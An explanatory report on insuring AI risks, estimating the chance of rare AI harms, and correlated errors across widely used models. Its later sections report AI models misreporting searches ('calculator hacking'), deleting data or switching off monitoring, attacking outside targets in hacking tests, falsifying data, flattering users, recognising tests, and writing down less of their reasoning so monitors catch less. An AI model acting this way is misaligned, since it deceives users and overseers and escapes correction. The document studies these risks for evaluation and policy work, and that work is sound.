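| The customer does not cause the loss on purpose | Cover would reward misconduct | False claims by a company about what its AI can do |

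By this test, insurers can cover some AI risks but not others. Leung and colleagues judge that two kinds of failure meet all six criteria: hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Such failures usually affect one company at a time, and a contract can cap the loss. Engineered pandemics and other disasters on that scale fail several criteria, and Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion.

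The favorable verdict on hallucinations is based partly on the prices that several insurers already quote for covering them. An insurer that quotes a price hopes to profit, but it may have misjudged the risk. When Leung and colleagues wrote, the specialist insurers Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had been selling AI policies for less than two years, and no insurer had published detailed claims data.

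CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports a harsher assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. Using a longer version of Berliner's list, the association found that generative AI as a whole fails the criteria for largest possible loss, frequency of losses and unequal information. CSIS considers unequal information the most serious problem, because insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Leung and colleagues reach a milder result partly because they have no separate criterion for unequal information. They also assess each risk separately, which is closer to how an underwriter decides.

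Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Insurers had no public position on most of the 1,430 combinations. Of the 461 on which they did, they claimed to cover 53 percent and excluded 20 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the policy neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded the threat. The 53 percent is an upper bound because it relies on marketing material, whereas a court would look at the contract.

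Insurance cover also poorly matches the incidents that have happened. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered drift, which had caused none of the incidents. Only three covered fraud using deepfakes (faked video, images or voices), which had become the most frequent kind of incident.

### Silence and exclusion

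Silent cover arises when a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes a risk, so an insurer can take on AI risk without having decided how much to accept. For example, a company that loses money to a faked video of its chief financial officer may have a crime policy written before such videos existed, and whether the insurer must pay can depend on how a court interprets one phrase. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was through silent cover. Insurers had accepted these risks without pricing them, and many did not know how large they were.

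Many insurers are now removing coverage for AI from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others. Verisk, an insurance data company, drafted the exclusions, which define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". If a firm publishes an AI-written brochure that defames a competitor, an insurer using the exclusion could refuse a claim that it would have paid if an employee had written the brochure.

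Some insurers have filed their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to policies for directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, and Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 threats as falling within it. They count only three for the Verisk forms, but warn that a literal reading could exclude many more. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI, and adds that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so these figures do not show how many policies already exclude it.

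An exclusion is the strictest tolerance an insurer can express, because the insurer refuses to cover the risk at any price. But an exclusion does not reduce the risk. A business that keeps using AI must pay for any harm from its own funds, and if it cannot, the victims bear the loss. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as effectively prohibited. AI adoption so far provides little evidence for or against that claim, because AI spread mostly under policies that did not mention it.

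### What specialist insurers offer and demand

A small market exists for policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has backed developers' guarantees about how well their models perform. Armilla covers errors by AI models and agents, and raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage for failures of AI agents. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines.

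These limits are low compared with the claims that large developers face. Anthropic agreed to a single settlement of $1.5 billion, which CSIS says Anthropic will pay from its own funds, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. AIUC's $50 million limit is one-twentieth of the $1 billion floor in California law and OpenAI's Governance Framework, so these policies can fully cover only losses below that floor.

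Specialist insurers can ask for evidence that ordinary ones do not. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote. To be certified, a company must have specific safeguards against hallucination and pass an outside evaluator's tests, repeated every quarter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework only recommends safeguards against hallucination, and the international management standard ISO 42001 does not mention hallucination. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes more often.

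Trout and colleagues also list questions an underwriter should ask, including whether an agent acts by itself or only makes recommendations, who can overrule it, and whether the company keeps logs that would show what went wrong. The answers affect claims as well as prices. If a company promises to keep a safeguard running and then switches it off, the insurer may have grounds to refuse payment. Such a condition resembles the rules in a safety framework, except that an outsider with money at stake enforces it.

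### Can insurers make developers more careful?

Some scholars and insurers argue that insurers can regulate AI through such prices and conditions. If a filter halved the yearly chance of a loss to 1 percent for the company with the $20,000 premium, the expected loss would fall to $5,000. With the same $4,000 for uncertainty, the premium would fall to $9,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $12,900. The company would save about $7,100 a year, so it would have reason to buy the filter if it cost less than that.

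This works only if the insurer can check that the filter exists and reduces losses. Otherwise the premium stays at $20,000, and the company has less reason to buy the filter than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard.

Even accurately priced premiums give a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the policy's cap. If the failure would cause $5 million of harm, the filter prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year, but the premium on a $500,000 policy still falls by only $7,100. A filter that costs $20,000 would then be worth buying for society, but not for the company unless it expects to pay for the harm above the cap itself.

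Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. There must first be something for insurers to correct, such as developers who could not pay for the damage they cause, who cut corners to beat rivals or who are overconfident. Trout finds all of these in frontier AI. Whether insurers succeed then depends on several conditions:

- They cover a few large customers, whose safety they can afford to inspect. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention.
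- They face large losses from rare accidents, so they cannot simply wait for claims to teach them the risk.
- They specialize in one industry or, better still, are mutuals, which means that their customers own them.
- They have few competitors, who could otherwise win over customers that an insurer had paid to make safer.
- The law makes clear who must pay for harm, preferably without requiring victims to prove carelessness.

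Evidence from other fields is mixed, as these conditions would predict. Studies suggest that pollution insurance sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but reduced severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks. American insurers and anesthesiologists pooled their records of malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the improvements. Deaths under anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely considered a major cause of the decline, but better equipment and training could explain part of it.

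### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and both sides cite it. Cyber insurers ask detailed questions about security and charge less for good answers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, urges them to treat AI the same way instead of excluding it. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which losses among insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. But businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey does not show that insurers caused the difference.

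Trout and colleagues also point out that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers have had much lower loss ratios than the rest of the market. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Ranking insurers by loss ratio will show a gap between the best and the average even if luck accounts for much of it. A loss ratio is also claims divided by premiums, so an insurer can improve it by raising prices or excluding more losses from coverage, without preventing any attacks.

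Trout reports the opposing case, made by the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They find that cyber insurers set prices mainly by crude measures, such as a customer's size and industry, so customers get little reward for better security. They also find that the lawyers insurers provide after an attack can hide damaging information, which protects the customer in court but makes it harder for others to learn from the attack. Ransomware criminals may also prefer victims whose insurers will pay.

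Trout argues that even crude pricing discourages large-scale use of a risky technology by making it more expensive. Insurers can also require specific controls without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. But Trout and colleagues concede that competition for customers delayed such requirements, and think that earlier action could have reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

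Cyber insurers have protected themselves much better than they have protected their customers. In 2017 an attack called NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was only 32 percent. Trout credits sound pricing but acknowledges that caps and exclusions helped. For businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover just 28 percent of the losses in an average breach. AI insurers could do as well financially while most of the harm from AI remained uninsured.

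Trout's proposal for frontier AI tries to avoid these failures. Governments would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with limits of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. A developer could not buy this insurance from a company that it alone owns. Trout expects ordinary insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably not to offer limits much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a compulsory pool of insurers if they did not.

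The proposal satisfies most of Trout's conditions, but it would also cover attacks by criminals who misuse a model, and Trout finds that insurers have particular difficulty preventing deliberate misuse. The proposal also does not settle who would decide how much risk is acceptable. The government would choose the catastrophes and the amount of cover, while the insurer would decide which precautions were sufficient. CSIS warns that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. In a mutual, the developers would again be judging the risks they impose on everyone else. Each would have a reason to stop its rivals from being reckless, though, because it would share the cost of their losses.

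## Estimating the chance of a rare AI harm

A limit of one in a million per year is useful only if someone can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. People can count cases of common harms, but they have to estimate the risk of a harm that is rare or has never happened, and testing alone is seldom enough to do that.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers give a model n independent tasks and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

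*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The same calculation gives the 30,000 patients that the Maestro trial would have needed.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials. Imperfect grading also raises the bound. If the grader misses half of all failures, a test with no recorded failures gives a bound of 6/n.

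Testers can afford to ask a chatbot three million short questions, but three million hour-long tasks for an AI agent would take one copy of the model about 340 years, or 1,000 copies about four months. The testers would also need tasks that resemble real use, which are much harder to arrange than computing time.

Software engineers reached this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid testing software for that long by running several separately written programs and using the majority's output, since the programs would rarely all fail at once. This reasoning assumes that the programs fail independently, but experiments had shown that separate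 teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Engineers who know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it no better than about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also found that other evidence, such as careful development and the record of earlier products, could add only modestly to what testing shows. Aviation authorities therefore judge flight software mainly by how engineers developed and checked it, not by a measured failure rate.

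### Breaking a disaster into stages

When an event is too rare to observe, analysts may be able to study the more common events that lead to it. For the imaginary dosing system, one death per 20 million requests is too rare for any pre-release trial to detect, but analysts can measure each of the three stages behind that estimate using simulated requests, studies of doctors and hospital records.

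The same method works for deliberate attacks, but the data are weaker. The table gives invented figures for a criminal group that uses an AI model to attack an electricity network. Each figure applies only if the earlier stages have succeeded, and the analyst thinks each could be three times too high or too low.

| Stage | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts the attack this year | 10% | 30% | 90% |
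| It gets useful help from the model despite the safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| It breaks into the control system | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| It stays hidden long enough to act | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| The blackout kills more than 50 people | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| **All five** | **1 in 2.7 million** | **1 in 11,000** | **1 in 46** |

The best estimate is within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths, but the high estimate is about 110 times that limit. Errors of a factor of three in each of five estimates multiply to a factor of 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), although no single estimate looked unreasonable.

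The errors may partly cancel out. If they are independent, and the factor of three marks a 95 percent range for each stage, the 95 percent range for the product is a factor of about 12 in either direction. The risk would then lie between about 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 950, so the analyst still could not tell whether it meets the limit. But errors are often not independent. An expert who overrates the model's usefulness to criminals will probably overrate it at every stage where the model helps.

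Dividing the risk into stages can also introduce errors. A group skilled enough to break into the control system is probably better than most at staying hidden, so an analyst who uses the average criminal's chance of escaping detection will underestimate the risk. The table also covers only one route to a deadly blackout, and any route the analyst has not thought of adds to the total risk. Such errors in the risk model matter more as the harm grows more extreme.

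### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When no data exist for a stage, analysts ask experts. In structured elicitation, they first write a question precise enough to have a definite answer, such as how many of 100 novices would complete a certain task within a month. Each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range. The experts then see one another's figures and reasons, usually anonymously so that nobody defers to the most senior person, and revise their answers. Some analysts also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

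The analysts must then combine the answers, and their choice of method can matter more than another round of discussion. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of a harm at one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 300, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000.

Experts' estimates can remain far apart even after long discussion. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists debated for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of short-term prediction. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups hardly converged, although participants had incentives to persuade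 one another. The tournament could not show which group to believe, partly because skill at predicting events a year or two ahead may not extend to questions about 2100.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) combine stages and expert judgment in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. It calculates the chance of success from a sequence of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

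Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, test whether an AI model can solve security problems. Experts estimated how each part of the attack would change if criminals had a model with a given score on them. Language models prompted to act as experts supplied further estimates. A computer then drew a random value from the range for each quantity and calculated the damage, repeating this many times to produce a range of outcomes.

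As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected damage of $20 million a year. If a better model raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $54 million, which is 2.7 times as high even though none of the three inputs rose by more than 50 percent.

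Cybercrime suits this method because it is common. Analysts can check the starting figure against police reports and insurance claims, so they need expert judgment mainly to estimate how much AI changes it. No such records exist for engineered pandemics. Even for cybercrime, the method is weakest when it infers real-world harm from a benchmark score, because a security puzzle in a test doesn't include a company's staff, who may notice an intrusion and shut it out. But once the experts have made their estimates, analysts can recalculate the expected damage as soon as a new model has a score.

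### Extrapolating from the worst answers

Testers can estimate the chance of jailbreaks and other rare outputs more directly, because they can ask a model the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but it has a measurable chance of answering. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small chances to predict failures that its test set is too small to contain.

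The researchers first estimate the probability that each test question gets a dangerous answer from the model. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 gets one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will get a dangerous answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. In practice, they fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

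The team tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question set sizes tested, the average error was larger, about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since most forecasts were much closer than that, a minority must have been extremely inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

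Jones and colleagues also show that a deployment can be dangerous even when no single question is especially dangerous. If people ask 500,000 questions, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good for an event nobody has yet seen, and a developer could use it to decide whether a safeguard needs more work before release. But the largest deployments in the experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while real models answer billions of questions a day. The forecast also covers only the model's answers. To estimate the chance that a harmful answer leads to a death, an analyst still needs probabilities for the later stages of the scenario, and those are doubtful.

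### Simulating a release

A developer can test a new model by replaying real conversations instead of writing test questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders check these replies for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds, and the researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts for the new model. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

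In tests on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations, the simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while tests made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

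For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was better mainly where rates changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

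The researchers cannot easily make their sample large enough to catch rare failures. With about 700,000 real replies to examine after release, they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 0.003 percent of replies. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations after release.

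### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, applies the method to an agent that acts on computer systems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Running an unreleased model on live systems could have caused the harm the company wanted to predict, so another language model simulated the systems' responses.

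A monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 (0.063 percent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135 percent) on the same tasks. Neither received a flag at grade 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

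The monitor flagged no grade 4 actions, the most severe kind, in 54,218 tasks. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate is below about one in 18,000. If OpenAI's staff gave the model a million such tasks a year, there could still be up to 55 grade 4 actions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 55 times as many tasks with no flags, and a monitor that never missed a case.

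The estimate also depends on how well the monitor detects misbehavior. The monitor relies heavily on the reasoning that the model writes out before acting, and OpenAI reports in the same document that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehavior that has become harder to detect. However, tests that look at actions suggest that much of the improvement is real. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted decoy in 55.4 percent of attempts at very hard hacking problems, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Weaker monitoring would still make future estimates less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

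The rate also depends on the tasks. For the same document, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. One sentence in the instructions changed the measured rate thirtyfold, so a rate measured on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another.

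### Models that suspect a test

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

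In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the other 4 percent of trials show how it ordinarily behaves. Three million clean trials would then count as only 120,000, and the bound would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. The actual loss of evidence may be far smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and act no differently. Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI notes that GPT-6 Astra may have attacked outside targets partly because it had worked out that they were simulated.

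Testers therefore need to know how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test, and they mostly do not. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and does not regard the low rates of misbehavior it found as substantial evidence either way. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, but it expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

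Simulating conversations by replaying real ones makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified 98.9 to 100 percent of ordinary tests. It classed only about 5 percent of simulated conversations as tests, and nearly the same share of real ones. The method works less well for agents. GPT-6 Astra showed test awareness in 9.6 percent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76 percent of the original traffic.

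### Attackers who learn and models that change

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent of the others, which isn't true when attackers share methods. If one person in a million finds a wording that defeats a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day, and the failure rate for that request may jump from one in a million to nearly 100%. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts apply best to accidental failures and unsophisticated misuse.

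A developer can partly allow for this by reporting how the risk grows with an attacker's effort. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model had to read, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time. That figure is more useful than a rate per attempt, but it still depends on which attacks Gray Swan had collected.

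Frequent model releases also make the chance of a rare harm harder to estimate. An aircraft's software may fly for decades and build up a record, while OpenAI's study covered four successive models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. Evidence from an old model is still useful after a new release, since the previous model's rate predicted the next one's well for many kinds of misbehavior. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no record of the earlier model could have shown how common it would be. A more capable model also attracts new uses that don't appear in conversations with its predecessor.

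### Whether a rough number is better than none

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that a developer that calls the risk only "low" because of these errors has still made an estimate. If it would refuse to release a model with a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, and it releases this one, it believes this model's chance is lower. Writing down the figure and its parts gives critics something specific to correct, which the word "low" does not. They can argue, for example, that 10 percent is too low for the second stage of the blackout scenario.

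In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, but still recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety. A developer could apply this by comparing the limit with its high estimate of the risk instead of its best estimate. In the blackout example, the developer would have to cut the risk by a factor of about 110 before release, or do research that narrows the range. This would give it a reason to study the risk further, whereas a developer judged on its best estimate gains nothing from learning that the uncertainty is large.

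A number can also give false assurance. Readers tend to remember "1 in 11,000" and forget the range around it. The developer usually supplies the inputs, and if it lowers each of the five estimates by 30 percent, well within their uncertainty, the estimated risk falls to about a sixth of its original value. Outside experts could supply the inputs instead, and developers could publish forecasts before release and let others score them afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose. Scoring would show whether a developer predicts common failures well, but it could not test a forecast for a disaster expected once in 10,000 years.

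Rough estimates are more reliable for comparing options than for proving that a limit has been met. In the blackout example, a safeguard that halves the chance of getting useful help from the model also halves the total risk, whatever the other four figures are. A developer can use that result to choose between two safeguards of equal cost, but not to show that the total risk is below 1 in 5,000, because the plausible range runs from 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 46.

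## Correlated harms from widely shared models

A developer that knows exactly how often its model fails may still not know how many people one failure would hurt. When millions of people use the same model, a single fault can reach all of them within days. This is a particular problem for insurers, who need losses to be independent.

### One fault and 1,000 claims

An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, more than 19 will occur in fewer than one year out of 200, so $19 million is enough to meet the European capital standard.

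Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in that model. The fault has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any year and would cost every customer $1 million. Each customer's risk is still 1 percent, and the expected number of losses is still ten (1,000 × 0.01). But the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the remaining year. Because that bad year comes more often than once in 200 years, the insurer needs $1 billion, about 53 times as much as before.

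An insurer's aggregate exposure is the total it could have to pay if one cause triggers many policies, in this case $1 billion. Past claims are a poor guide to this exposure. The insurer would have a 90 percent chance of paying nothing in its first ten years of selling these policies, and it might then conclude that its prices were too high. The 1-in-200 standard can also leave the exposure uncovered. If the fault had a yearly chance of one in 250, the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against the fault, although the fault would still cost $1 billion.

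Selling more policies doesn't reduce the money an insurer needs per policy if one shared fault can trigger claims on all of them. With 10,000 independent policies, the 1-in-200 year produces about 127 claims, so the insurer needs a third less money per policy than with 1,000. With a shared fault, that year produces 10,000 claims, and the insurer needs the full $1 million for each policy.

### The same fault in hospitals

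Benefit-risk analysis and individual risk limits can miss a shared fault because they consider each person separately. Suppose the imaginary dosing system, with its 2 million patients, now causes two deaths a year on average while its warnings save 200 lives. The two deaths might come from unrelated errors in different hospitals. Or ordinary errors might kill nobody, and the average might come from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update kills 2,000 patients.

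| | Unrelated errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly risk of death per patient | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Lives saved per death caused | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly chance that one cause kills 50 or more | practically none | 1 in 1,000 |

A patient deciding whether to accept the system would have no reason to prefer one column to the other, and a regulator comparing benefits with risks per patient would reach the same verdict on both. But the shared fault is five times as likely as HSE's limit allows for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths, which is 1 in 5,000 per year.

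An ALARP calculation can also treat the two risks as equal. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, removing either risk is worth £4 million a year. The company would have to spend more on the shared fault only if the regulator demanded a larger disproportion factor for disasters.

Two thousand deaths once in 1,000 years add up to the same total as two deaths every year, so it is reasonable to consider the deaths themselves equally bad, but a mass event also does other damage. Hospitals can't treat thousands of overdoses at once, and they would all have to switch off the system together, so patients it would have saved would die. When errors are unrelated, hospitals can investigate the first death and prevent some of the later ones. One advantage of a shared system is that a single correction repairs it everywhere.

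### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model share its faults, and models from different developers may share faults too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

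Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches whom careful recruiters would also have rejected, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap.

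Newer models still share many errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test that includes classifying passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong. Independent errors would have overlapped on two or three passages, but the two models shared 27. Ambiguous passages may explain some of this overlap. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test.

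Insurers and regulators care most about the chance that every model fails together, and correlations between pairs of models can understate it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 suppliers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. That 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

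The evidence conflicts on how much using different suppliers helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of language models to judge product data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared the trading decisions of seven models and found that more capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a supplier made no significant difference. With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a modest effect from sharing a supplier.

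Even a real fall in correlation may prevent few shared errors. Suppose a hospital's dosing model is wrong in 10 percent of difficult cases, and a second model that checks it is wrong in 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for correlated errors:

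*both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. In one experimental comparison, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the hospital, that would reduce the share of cases in which both models are wrong from about 2.9 to 2.2 percent, which is still more than four times the rate if their errors were independent. In the experiment, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. It rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity.

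Similar behavior is not always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline.

These studies mostly measure errors on tests, not losses that occur at the same time. Two models with the same weakness may fail months apart, in different companies. But the studies do undermine the assumption that a second model is an independent safeguard.

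### Few suppliers, and other common causes

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Every application that used the updated model could have started behaving differently at once, without its owner doing anything. Trout and colleagues also report that most application developers keep a second supplier ready. This helps if the first supplier stops working, but not if its answers get worse and nobody notices.

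Losses can also coincide without a fault in any model. A single court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something their AI systems had been doing for years. Governments can restrict a model too. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

No shared AI fault has yet caused a major insured loss, so the closest measured case comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Actuarial Post's *Implications for Cyber ReInsurers from Crowdstrike event* dates the corrected file to 78 minutes after the faulty one, but airlines were still canceling flights days later.

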